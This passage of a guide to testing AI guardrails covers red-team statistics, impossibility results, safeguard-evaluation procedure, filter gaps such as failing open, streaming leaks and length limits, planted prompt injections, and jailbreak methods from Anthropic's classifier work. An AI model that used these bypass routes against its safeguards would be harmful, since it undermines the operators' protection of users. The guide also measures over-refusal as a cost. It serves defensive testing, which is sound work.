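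For rarer failures, the same test gives little evidence. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, running all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the public test set mentioned earlier, without a failure improves the odds that the lower rate is correct by a factor of only 1.3.

Kaur extends the calculation to adaptive attacks, where the evidence from a failed attack depends on how much more likely it was to beat a worse guardrail. If an attack would beat a bad guardrail 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, a single failure multiplies the odds that the guardrail is good by nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when the unacceptable failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%. But if the attack would beat the good guardrail 85% of the time, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

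Kaur's rates are illustrative, and testers rarely know the real ones. They can still apply the idea by running the same attack on a guardrail they know is weak, such as a short list of banned words. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real guardrail is little evidence that the real guardrail is strong.

### Is there always a prompt that works?

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it (*Robust AI Security and Alignment*, *IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026). Vassilev adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that a consistent system with a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement.

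Vassilev treats a guardrail as a "checker" that accepts a statement only when it receives a proof it can verify. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. Vassilev then considers the statement that every program able to print a given forbidden prompt is longer than n bits. This statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each prints at most one prompt.

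Suppose the checker could verify, for some prompt, that no program shorter than n bits prints it. Someone could then write a program that searches through every prompt and every proof until the checker accepts a proof of this statement, then prints that prompt. The program would consist of some fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, so for a large enough n it would be shorter than n bits. It would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. So for such n, the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt, even where it is true.

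The proof leaves a gap between this result and the conclusion about guardrails. The statement that the checker can't verify is about program length, not about whether a prompt is harmful. It follows that a harmful prompt gets through only if guardrails block nothing except what they can prove to be forbidden, and most real filters block on suspicion. A filter that blocked every message would never let a harmful one through, and neither would one that allowed only ten approved questions. The conclusion can therefore apply only to guardrails that let users write more or less freely.

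The conclusion is very plausible for those guardrails, but the test results above are better evidence for it than the proof is. Vassilev also gives a version of the proof for models with limited input length, and points out that the limits are now so large that nobody could test every possible prompt.

Even if the conclusion is right, the proof doesn't establish how many prompts would work or how hard it would be to find one. By its standard, a filter that fails on one prompt in a trillion is as imperfect as one that fails on half of all prompts. The proof also gives attackers no method for constructing such a prompt, as Vassilev emphasises. A supplier can't use it to excuse a poor result, because it doesn't explain why one guardrail fails so much more often than another.

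Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related result that does take computing time into account. They also require the filter to accept ordinary prompts, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. They show that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, for some models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the filter doesn't have time to find a meaning that the model can work out.

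Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proof are contrived. Their result identifies a real risk in protecting a powerful model with a small, fast filter, but it doesn't show that any commercial model has this weakness. An output filter avoids this problem because it checks what the model wrote, although Ball and colleagues prove that output filters have limits of their own.

### Testing and updating continuously

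Because no guardrail is likely to be perfect, Vassilev proposes a continuous process. Red teams look for prompts that get past the guardrails, developers update the guardrails against each one found, and the operator prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

Some companies automate part of their adversarial testing. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, recommends running a set of attacks automatically whenever the model, its prompts or an agent's configuration changes. This is sensible, but these attacks are written in advance, so people or adaptive programs still have to look for new weaknesses.

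Updates can also give a false sense of progress. A developer who blocks the exact wording a red team used will pass a repeat of the test, even if a slight variation still gets through. Red teams should try new variations after each update. The developer should also rerun the sample of ordinary traffic, because each new rule may block some legitimate messages.

### A procedure for testing against attackers

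*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse and comes with a template of questions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, wrote it for companies that develop the most capable models, but most of it also works for a single application.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers should first state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume. "The chatbot is robust" is too vague to test. For the healthcare subsidy chatbot, a testable claim would be that a member of the public with no special access and up to 100 attempts will obtain advice on changing a dose in fewer than 5% of scenarios.

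A claim that a guardrail withstands attacks must specify the attacker's limits, including the number of attempts, the time and computing power available, the attacker's skill, and whether the attacker can see scores or only answers. The operator may need to enforce some of these limits. For example, a claim based on 100 attempts is worth little if users can get more by opening new accounts.

The developer then lists the safeguards, which the AI Security Institute divides into three groups. The first stops users from getting harmful output and includes the chatbot's input and output filters. The second keeps some people from using the system at all, for example through a ban on abusive accounts. The third keeps the other safeguards effective over time and includes a process for reporting new jailbreaks. Listing them together helps testers notice when a claim about a filter depends on account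 bans.

The next step is to gather evidence, which can include red teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks. Red teams can attack the safeguards together or one at a time. To support the example claim, the testers could write 60 separate scenarios and allow the full 100 attempts in each. If no attack succeeds, the success rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a filter with no misses. The sample size is 60, not 6,000, because attempts in the same scenario are related. The result applies only to attackers about as capable as the testers.

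The developer also needs a plan to retest the guardrails regularly, since new jailbreaks can make a good result out of date. The plan should set a date for the next test and list the events that would bring it forward, such as the publication of a new kind of attack.

In the final step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough to justify the claim, and writes down why. The AI Security Institute recommends having outsiders either gather the evidence, for example through a bug bounty or a specialist red team, or assess the evidence the developer has gathered. It also sees value in publishing the justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary. Reviewers should receive the complete record of attempts, including any the developer excluded, because leaving out even a few successful attacks could change the conclusion.

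## Testing the guardrail inside the application

After connecting a guardrail to its application, a team needs to check how much the guardrail changes what users receive and whether it runs on every message. Both depend on the model, the other filters and the code that joins them, so the team can't determine either by testing the guardrail alone.

### Four configurations

The tester runs the same harmful and harmless requests through the model alone, the model with the input filter, the model with the output filter, and the model with both. The system prompt and the search component stay the same throughout. Suppose the results for 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests are as follows:

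| | Harmful answers that reach users (of 1,000) | Harmless requests left unanswered (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 200 |
| Model with input filter | 20 | 350 |
| Model with output filter | 15 | 300 |
| Model with both filters | 8 | 430 |

Of 100 harmful answers, the input filter alone prevents 80 and the output filter alone prevents 85. Together they prevent only 92, because either one alone would stop 73 of those. Adding the output filter to the input filter therefore prevents just 12 more. If the two filters made independent errors, it would prevent 17 of the 20 that the input filter misses.

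A team deciding whether to keep a filter should therefore compare the full application with the same application without that filter. Here, switching off the output filter would let through 12 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, but it would also let through 80 answers per 10,000 harmless requests that the filter now blocks. If only 0.5% of messages are harmful, the filter blocks answers to about 130 harmless requests for every harmful answer it stops.

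### Logging every verdict

Many applications stop processing a message as soon as one filter blocks it. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, says in its documentation that later guardrails do not run when its built-in filter for sensitive data blocks a request. The log then contains no model answer or output filter result for that request, so the team can't tell from the log what would happen if they loosened or replaced the first filter.

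Testers can get the missing verdicts by running the filters in a log-only mode, where each filter records its verdict but blocks nothing. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes such a mode for Model Armor, Google's service for screening prompts and responses. For each request, the tester saves both filters' verdicts and scores, the model's answer, and a label marking that answer as harmful, acceptable or a refusal. If nobody saved the scores, IMDA suggests rerunning the classifier on the items, though this works only if the supplier hasn't changed the classifier since.

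With a complete log, the tester can calculate all four rows of the table from one run. An answer would have reached the user of the full application only if both filters allowed it. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so using one run also removes some of the differences that could be due to chance. IMDA recommends repeating at least some of the tests to see how much the results vary.

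The shortcut works only for filters that simply allow or block. A filter that masks an identity number changes what the model reads, so it needs a separate run. A log-only run also can't show that blocking works, so the tester should still run the finished application with blocking on and compare the number of harmful answers with the number predicted from the log. If the prediction is 8 and the application returns 20, the number expected with the input filter alone, the output filter probably isn't working.

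### Checking that "off" means off

Testers can easily test the wrong configuration. With Model Armor, a developer can name a set of rules in each request or set project-wide minimum rules, which Google Cloud calls floor settings. If the project has floor settings, Model Armor still runs when a request names no rules. Naming rules in a request overrides the floor settings and stops Gemini's own safety filters from running. A tester who compares requests with and without named rules may therefore be comparing two different guardrails.

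A guardrail can also be off when the team thinks it is on. Many applications send their model calls through a gateway, a program that can apply filters on the way. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* warns that a guardrail on its gateway inspects no traffic until the developer attaches it somewhere. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* gives "input only" as the default for another gateway, so developers who also want to check answers have to change a setting. Model Armor's floor settings start in log-only mode, which is convenient for testing but leaves users unprotected if nobody changes it before launch.

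Testers can also mistake a model's own refusal for a block by the guardrail. When a developer on Microsoft's support forum reported refusals that continued after the content filters had been disabled, Jha (2025) replied that they probably came from the model itself. The technical response usually shows which it was. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt returns an error with the code 400, while a blocked answer carries the label "content_filter". A model's refusal has neither. Testers would catch most of these mistakes if they started every run with one prompt and one answer that the filters should certainly block, and checked for those signs.

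### What harmless users lose

False alarms from the model and the guardrail add up, except where both stop the same requests. In the table, the model without the guardrail refuses 200 of the 10,000 harmless requests. The input filter also blocks 200, but 50 of those are requests the model would also refuse, so users lose 200 + 200 − 50 = 350 answers.

The filter's false alarm rate is 2%, but adding it blocks only 150 more answers, or 1.5%. Similarly, if a developer got the model to stop refusing harmless requests, users would get back only 150 of the 200 answers, because the filter would still block the other 50.

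If the model and the filter made independent mistakes, both would wrongly block only about 4 of the same requests, and users would lose 396 answers in total. An overlap of 50 suggests that the same alarming words trigger both, as they might in a question about insurance cover after a suicide attempt.

More layers usually mean more false alarms. Five checks that each block 2% of harmless requests would together block 9.6% if their errors were independent (1 − 0.98⁵), even though each check looks acceptable alone. The total is lower when the checks block the same harmless requests, although overlap is a problem when they miss the same harmful ones. A team that adds a very different kind of filter to catch what the first one misses should check whether it also blocks harmless requests that the first one allows.

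The count gives every lost answer the same weight, but some leave the user with less help than others. A model that declines to discuss doses may still refer the user to a pharmacist, whereas a filter usually returns a stock apology. IMDA suggests grading refusals, for example by whether they give a reason.

### Calls that skip the filter

An application may call the model from a chat window, a mobile app and a nightly job that summarises conversations. If a developer forgets the filter in the mobile app or the nightly job, testing the chat window won't reveal it. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), the notes to a software-testing podcast, recommends trying to call the model directly from background tasks and confirming that the attempt fails.

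The tester can also try every route with a message that the filter should block, and compare the number of calls in the model supplier's log with the number in the filter's log. If the model received 10,000 prompts and the input filter checked 9,400, at least 600 prompts bypassed the filter.

Some filters exclude certain kinds of content by design. Google Cloud doesn't support screening prompts that contain uploaded documents, such as PDFs, through this integration, so developers have to send the documents to Model Armor separately. Microsoft excludes audio models such as Whisper from its content filtering. If the application accepts files or speech, the tester should put the same forbidden request in a typed message, a document and a recording.

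### When the filter fails or runs late

If a filter returns an error or takes too long, the application can either stop (failing closed) or continue without screening (failing open). Two of the largest cloud platforms fail open. Microsoft states that a request still completes without filtering if its filtering system is down or can't finish in time. The response has the normal success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results field. Google Cloud skips Model Armor and continues if the service is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region.

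The software that connects the filter to the application can change this behaviour. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can use Model Armor too, but by default it blocks any attachment that Model Armor can't scan. Developers can change one setting to let these attachments through unscanned. API7 also lets developers choose what happens when a check can't finish, but notes that some streaming paths follow stricter or fixed rules, so a test of ordinary responses doesn't cover streamed ones.

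A tester can simulate a filter failure by replacing the filter with a dummy service that returns an error, exceeds the time limit or sends an incomplete response. Nobody outside Microsoft can take down Azure's built-in filter, but a tester can feed the application a saved response containing the filter error and check whether the application still shows the answer. Google Cloud warns in its troubleshooting advice that its sensitive-data filter may fail or not run if the filter's template is in the wrong region or the account lacks the right access, so a tester could create either condition in a copy of the application.

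Short outages can substantially raise a good filter's miss rate. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful messages when it runs, but fails open on 0.5% of all messages, letting them through unchecked. Its overall miss rate is then about 1.5%, compared with 1% in a test of the filter alone. An attacker who could trigger the failure, perhaps by sending text that takes a long time to scan, would get far more harmful messages through.

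Failing closed is the better choice for the healthcare chatbot, since a user can wait or phone a clinic. For an internal tool whose guardrail only screens for swearing, losing the whole service might be worse than an occasional rude answer.

### Text that appears before the check finishes

Many chatbots stream an answer, showing each part as the model writes it. The output filter can check each part before or after the user sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. By default, AWS checks each part first. Its faster asynchronous mode sends text immediately and blocks the rest if it finds a problem, but it can't mask sensitive data.

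Microsoft offers a similar choice. The asynchronous mode in Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden text, or roughly 170 words. "Take half a tablet a day" is 24 characters long, so a user could read all of the forbidden advice well before the warning. Microsoft advises developers to remove the text from the screen when the warning arrives.

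Other products handle streaming differently. Documentation for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails on Mintlify shows that, when streaming is on, text goes to the user before the output check by default. F5 returns nothing until it has screened the complete answer, even if the application asked for streaming. Some checks need the complete answer. Salesforce's *Token Streaming* explains that Salesforce can't check for hallucinations before then.

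A test that scores only the final screen would miss text that appeared briefly and then vanished. The tester should record everything the user's device receives, with timestamps, and report how many characters of forbidden text arrived before the block.

Even a filter that checks text before showing it may check it in pieces. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters for agents, which is shorter than many sentences. A filter that checks each piece without the earlier text could miss advice that spans two pieces. NeMo Guardrails reduces this risk by carrying over 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from the previous piece. Testers should place forbidden sentences at the start of an answer, at the end, and across the boundary between two pieces.

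### Long documents and conversations

A filter may accept less text than the model it protects. According to Google Cloud, Model Armor's checks for jailbreaks, harmful content and child sexual abuse material are limited to 10,000 tokens, while its sensitive-data check allows 130,000. If a longer text produces no match, the filter returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". An application that blocks only on "match found" would treat that text as safe.

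The tester can provoke the fault by hiding the same forbidden instruction at the start, middle and end of documents just below and just above the length limit. The application should reject a text that is too long or split it into parts the filter can check, preferably with overlap so that no instruction gets cut in half.

A message that is harmless by itself may be harmful in the context of a conversation. For example, a user might name a medicine in one message, mention its price in the next, and then ask "so would half be enough?" Kong's gateway can send the filter either only what the user wrote or the whole exchange, including the system prompt and the model's responses, so the tester needs to know which setting is in use. A filter that rereads the whole conversation may keep blocking a user for one message sent much earlier. The test set should therefore include conversations that gradually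 become harmful and ones that start out harmful but become harmless.

### Tool calls and planted instructions

An agent can do harm through its tool calls even when its final answer is harmless. If it sends a customer's records to a stranger and then tells the user "Done", a filter that checks only the final answer won't catch it, so the tester has to inspect the log of tool calls too.

IMDA recommends listing every outside source the application reads, planting instructions in a few harmless-looking documents or emails, and then making ordinary requests that lead the application to read them. The agent should treat the planted text as information and not follow it. IMDA also describes planting made-up marker phrases in data to test for leaks. A tester could put one in a confidential file and search the outgoing tool calls for it.

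In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested how well open guardrails handle these problems. It first ran ten prompt injection detectors on attacks hidden in 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables from BIPIA, a public benchmark, and on 11,248 harmless items from a different dataset. The table shows six of the detectors. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

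| Detector | Recall on emails | Recall on tables | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| Pangolin | 67% | 77% | about 32% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

This Sentinel is not GovTech's service of the same name. Mozilla.ai considers PIGuard a strong guardrail that is permissive enough towards harmless prompts. Its recall is high, but it flagged a quarter of harmless items, which would make it unusable as an automatic block in most applications. Its F1 of 0.91 on tables doesn't reflect this because most of the items were harmful, as in RabakBench.

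The harmless items also weren't emails or tables, so a detector could have done well partly by recognising which dataset an item came from, as Fomin's classifiers did. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how often a detector would flag an ordinary email. Still, Sentinel's fall from 82% to 2% is strong evidence that a detector needs testing on each kind of content the agent reads.

Mozilla.ai then used two language-model judges, FlowJudge and GLIDER, to look for faulty tool calls among 13,054 examples from the HammerBench benchmark. A correct call had to include enough parameters, suit the user's request and use a tool that existed. GLIDER had a precision of 0.45, a recall of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.38. FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.09, which rose to 0.5 when its instructions included three worked examples.

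A tester who compares only F1 scores between runs can miss changes in the individual verdicts. FlowJudge's F1 was 0.5 in each of three repeated runs, but its verdicts on individual calls agreed poorly between runs, with a kappa of 0.26 or 0.27. It gave one correct call a failing score twice and a passing score once, with explanations that contradicted themselves.

Neither judge was designed for this task, and Mozilla.ai notes that newer guardrails had appeared since the test. Ordinary code can check whether a tool exists and whether a call includes the required parameters, so a judge only needs to assess relevance.

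### Changi Airport's chatbot

Changi Airport Group, which runs Singapore's main airport, had two companies test its chatbot, AskMax, in the Global AI Assurance Pilot. That trial informed IMDA's Starter Kit. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* describes the tests. The chatbot answers travellers' questions on topics such as check-in, shops and transport. It has an input filter for off-topic or inappropriate questions, a search component, a language model and an output filter.

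PRISM Eval, a company in Paris, looked for harmful behaviour in six categories, including misinformation, illegal activities and hate. It sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts to a copy of the chatbot, using software that refined its prompts as it went. A language-model judge scored each response from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information. PRISM Eval counted a score of 3 or more as a successful attack.

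It reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful response, but there is no accepted standard for how many steps make a public chatbot robust enough. It also compared AskMax with standalone language models from its own leaderboard, which AI Verify Foundation describes as a limited comparison. AskMax's own model with the filters off would have been a better reference point.

Guardrails AI, a San Francisco company, simulated ordinary customers in about 100 multi-turn conversations on each topic. It used separate automated judges to detect false claims, toxic language and needless refusals. The judge for false claims split each response into individual statements and checked them against the airport's information. Guardrails AI revised the judges three or four times before they matched the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Reviewers then checked a sample of verdicts from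 across the topics.

The testers changed their priorities partway through because the conversations revealed patterns nobody had planned for. Guardrails AI concluded that fixed test sets cover only a small part of what users do, and that testers need normal-looking conversations to find the most likely failures. PRISM Eval's software was mainly intended for testing models, and the case study recommends adding attacks suited to complete chatbots with filters.

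In the case study, the airport's team and PRISM Eval each spent about 50 hours on the adversarial test, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform during the pilot, which broke the existing scripts, so the team had to adjust them before finishing the remaining categories.

AI Verify Foundation published no scores, and both companies judged AskMax by its responses, without separate results for its filters. The case is a good guide to organising a test, but it gives no evidence of how much the filters helped. Replaying a few thousand saved prompts on the copy of the chatbot, with each filter on and off, would have been a convenient way to measure this. PRISM Eval would also have had to rerun its adaptive attack in each configuration, because prompts refined against one set of filters may not be the most effective against another.

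## Deciding whether to fix the guardrail or the model

When a test finds harmful answers, the team has to decide what to change. If it has logged the filter's verdict and the model's own answer for every request, as described earlier, the team can see which one failed each time.

### Sorting the harmful requests

Suppose the healthcare subsidy chatbot has an input filter but no output filter. The team sends it 1,000 requests that it shouldn't fulfil, with the filter in log-only mode so that every request reaches the model.

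| | Filter flags the request | Filter misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 720 | 180 |
| Model complies | 70 | 30 |

Both worked on 720 requests, which need no fix but are worth keeping for later tests.

The filter missed 180 requests that the model refused. These misses cause no harm today, but if a new version of the model began to comply with such requests, the filter would let them through. The team can wait to fix the misses until it plans to change the model.

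On 70 requests, the model wrote a harmful answer and only the filter blocked it. Those answers would reach the user whenever the filter failed open or skipped a long document. That may be tolerable for mild content if the filter rarely fails, but not for instructions on making a weapon.

The remaining 30 got past both, so the team should read all of them first. IMDA points out that a bad score sometimes comes from a faulty automated judge rather than the application. It also warns that an application with 99% accuracy may still fail dangerously in the other 1%, so the team should consider the severity of failures as well as their number.

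The table means something different for an output filter. A refusal contains nothing to catch, so flagging one is a false alarm, and only the row where the model complies measures the filter's recall.

The totals don't yet point to a fix. IMDA recommends breaking results down by type of harm, which in this example gives:

| | Both work | Only the model protects | Only the filter protects | Neither works |
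|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on doses (200 requests) | 20 | 148 | 4 | 28 |
| Abuse and hate (500) | 430 | 22 | 47 | 1 |
| Self-harm (300) | 270 | 10 | 19 | 1 |

Almost all of the harmful answers are about doses. The input filter flagged only 24 of the 200 dose requests, but under the policy described earlier, the team wants the model to receive these requests and decline them politely. A stricter input filter would therefore be the wrong fix. The team has to either change the model's behaviour or add an output filter.

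### Sorting the harmless requests

The team also sends 10,000 ordinary questions and sorts them in the same way.

| | Filter blocks the question | Filter allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 30 | 210 |
| Model answers | 40 | 9,720 |

Users lose 280 answers. Improving the filter alone would restore 40 of them, and making the model less cautious alone would restore 210. The other 30 need both fixes.

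Suppose the team reads the 210 and finds that 150 ask which subsidies cover a particular medicine. The model seems to apply its instruction "do not give medical advice" to any question that names a drug. Making that instruction stricter might prevent some of the 28 harmful answers about doses, but it would probably add to the 150.

A better plan is to rewrite the instruction so that the model explains the subsidies for any medicine but never tells a user to start it, stop it or change the dose. Even if this halved the harmful answers about doses, 14 would remain. Adding an output filter that caught 90% of them would leave only one or two, so the team should do both.

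The output filter would also limit the harm if a new model refused fewer dose requests. The input filter currently lets through 176 of the 200 dose requests, and the model refuses most of them. If a new model complied with half of those 176, users would receive 88 harmful answers without the output filter and about 9 with it.

### What the filter's scores reveal

If the filter itself is at fault, its scores help explain why. The table below applies IMDA's score diagnosis, mentioned earlier, to misses and false alarms.

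| Error | What the team finds | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | Score near zero | The filter doesn't recognise the content | Add a different classifier or a rule, or retrain the filter |
| Miss | Raised score, but below the threshold | The threshold is too high for that category | Lower it for that category and accept more false alarms |
| False alarm | Score just above the threshold | The threshold is too low | Raise it, especially for mild content |
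| False alarm | Score far above the threshold | The filter misreads harmless language | Give it examples of harmless use, or retrain it |
| False alarm | A fixed rule fired | The rule is too broad | Remove ambiguous words from the list |

Whether a missed request scored close enough to the threshold to be fixed by lowering it depends on how the filter scores harmless messages. Suppose the request scores 0.30 and the threshold is 0.80. If only one harmless message in 1,000 scores 0.30 or more, the filter has clearly separated the request from normal traffic, and a lower threshold would catch it while blocking few harmless messages. If one in ten scores that high, lowering the threshold to 0.30 would block a tenth of harmless messages, so the team should treat the request as unrecognised.

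Even a clear diagnosis may not justify a change. In the example, the filter missed 34 requests about abuse, hate or self-harm, but the model refused 32 of them. Suppose 20 of the 34 scored between 0.60 and 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would raise recall on those topics from 95.8% to 98.3%, but it could prevent at most two harmful answers. If it also blocked another 100 of the 10,000 harmless questions, most teams would leave the threshold alone.

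Some filters don't produce a score to examine. For a language-model judge, IMDA suggests looking for cases where the judge misinterpreted the context. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions sometimes corrects these errors.

When the model fails, the team also needs to find out why. IMDA recommends checking whether the system prompt explicitly forbids the behaviour, then running the model with the system prompt but without retrieved passages or earlier messages. If the failure disappears, the cause is probably in those passages or messages. A team that finds harmful text in its own database can delete it, redact part of it or tell the model how to handle it. Deleting it isn't always sensible, since a legal application may need to quote unpleasant material.

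### Comparing the fixes

The next table compares six possible fixes. The times are rough estimates for a small team and leave out retesting.

| Fix | Time needed | How easy to undo | Main side effect | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | Minutes | Very easy | Fewer misses mean more false alarms, and the reverse | Anyone whose filter has an adjustable threshold |
| Add a filter | Days to weeks | Easy | More delay and more false alarms | The application team |
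| Rewrite the system prompt | Hours | Easy | Answers on other subjects may change | The application team |
| Train the model further | Weeks or more | Possible if the old version still exists | The model may get worse at other tasks | Whoever controls the model |
| Switch to another model | Days to weeks | Possible while the old model is still available | Every answer may change | The application team |
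| Remove a tool or data | Hours | Easy | Users lose a feature | The application team |

A customer who rents a model through an API usually can't retrain it. Some suppliers offer limited fine-tuning, but the customer can't control most of the model's safety training. The customer can still change the system prompt or switch to another model.

The system prompt is the first thing to try changing because it is very easy to change. IMDA suggests simple, explicit instructions, such as telling the model to refuse requests for passwords even when the user says the request is urgent. It cautions that fixing one kind of failure this way may cause another. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, so this fix is better suited to mild failures than to dangerous ones.

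The quickest fix doesn't have to be the permanent one. If an agent has sent customer records to a stranger, the team should remove the agent's access to the records that day and then look for the cause. A team could also lower a filter's threshold for two weeks and accept the false alarms while it builds a better filter.

### How much the choice of model matters

Switching models can make a large difference even without a guardrail. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* tests how models respond to harmful requests when they act as a general chatbot, a physics tutor, a career adviser or a writer of job descriptions. The requests include recruitment scams and job advertisements that break Singapore's fair employment rules. Each model receives 50 adversarial prompts from RabakBench, the Singapore test set described earlier. A language-model judge classifies each response as a rejection, a safe redirection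 or engagement with the request, and the first two count as refusals.

In the August 2026 results, the 50 listed models refused between 76% and 96% of the requests. The weakest model engaged with 24% of them, six times as many as the strongest. If a filter missed 20% of each model's failures, users would get harmful answers to 4.8% of requests with the weakest model and 0.8% with the strongest. The filter would have to miss no more than about 3% of the weakest model's failures to bring its rate down to 0.8%.

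A newer model isn't always safer. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus refused 92% of the requests, while Qwen3.7 Plus refused 84%. A team that upgraded for better performance on other tasks could double its harmful answers.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Even if each model answered 200 prompts, 50 in each of the four roles, a model with the average score of 87% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 91%, which overlaps all three of GovTech's bands. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how models respond to harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

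A filter may not make up for a weak model. Chua and colleagues found that 13 guardrails did much worse on RabakBench, so a filter may well miss the same Singlish requests that the model answers.

### Guardrail first

GovTech favours a separate guardrail because a team can test it, adjust it and keep it when the model changes. One guardrail can also serve many applications. Thian reports that LionGuard 2 is available as a service for any text-based system, so improving it could help every application that uses it.

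The best evidence for this position comes from Anthropic, which has spent several years building classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and restrict. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. Language models generated training examples from these rules, and the team translated and paraphrased the examples and disguised them as jailbreaks. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it.

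Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. One apparent success exploited a mistake in the surrounding code. A better classifier or model would not have fixed it, because the code let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

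The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds, made the training data more varied and used a smaller model for the classifiers. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the revised system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

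The fall in refusals from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement, because the revised system covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new methods to the prototype's wider set of rules, false refusals were about 1.74%. Revising the guardrail alone still greatly reduced refusals, although no red team had attacked the revised version.

They also compared the classifiers with the model's own safety training, using a sample of prompts from the red-team exercise:

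| | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these prompts, the classifiers reduced harmful output far more than the safety training did. The last two rows are from the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but the revised version did even better. The comparison is less informative about the safety training, because many attackers had reworded their questions until they looked harmless. That probably explains why even the model without safety training gave harmful detail only 16% of the time.

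### Revising the guardrail again

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next round of changes. Further testing had revealed two ways to get past the earlier design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a block of code and ask the model to put them together. An attacker could also have the model use innocent words for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt.

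These tricks made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. But the difference between the two suggested that attackers could find tricks that reduced accuracy less.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This worked but cost more to run, so the team screened every exchange with a cheaper classifier first and ran the exchange classifier only on those it flagged. If the cheaper classifier costs a third as much and flags a tenth of the traffic, the pair costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of what running the exchange classifier on everything would cost.

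The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores. The probe shared fewer mistakes with the larger classifier than another ordinary classifier did, so the combination stopped more attacks.

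The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
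| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, the design that uses the most computing. Relative to the earlier design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the earlier design added about as much computing as Anthropic's first version did, the final one adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

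The improvement in refusals is smaller than it may seem. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version. But when they rebuilt the earlier design, its rate was only 0.073%, and two designs in the table refused less than the final one.

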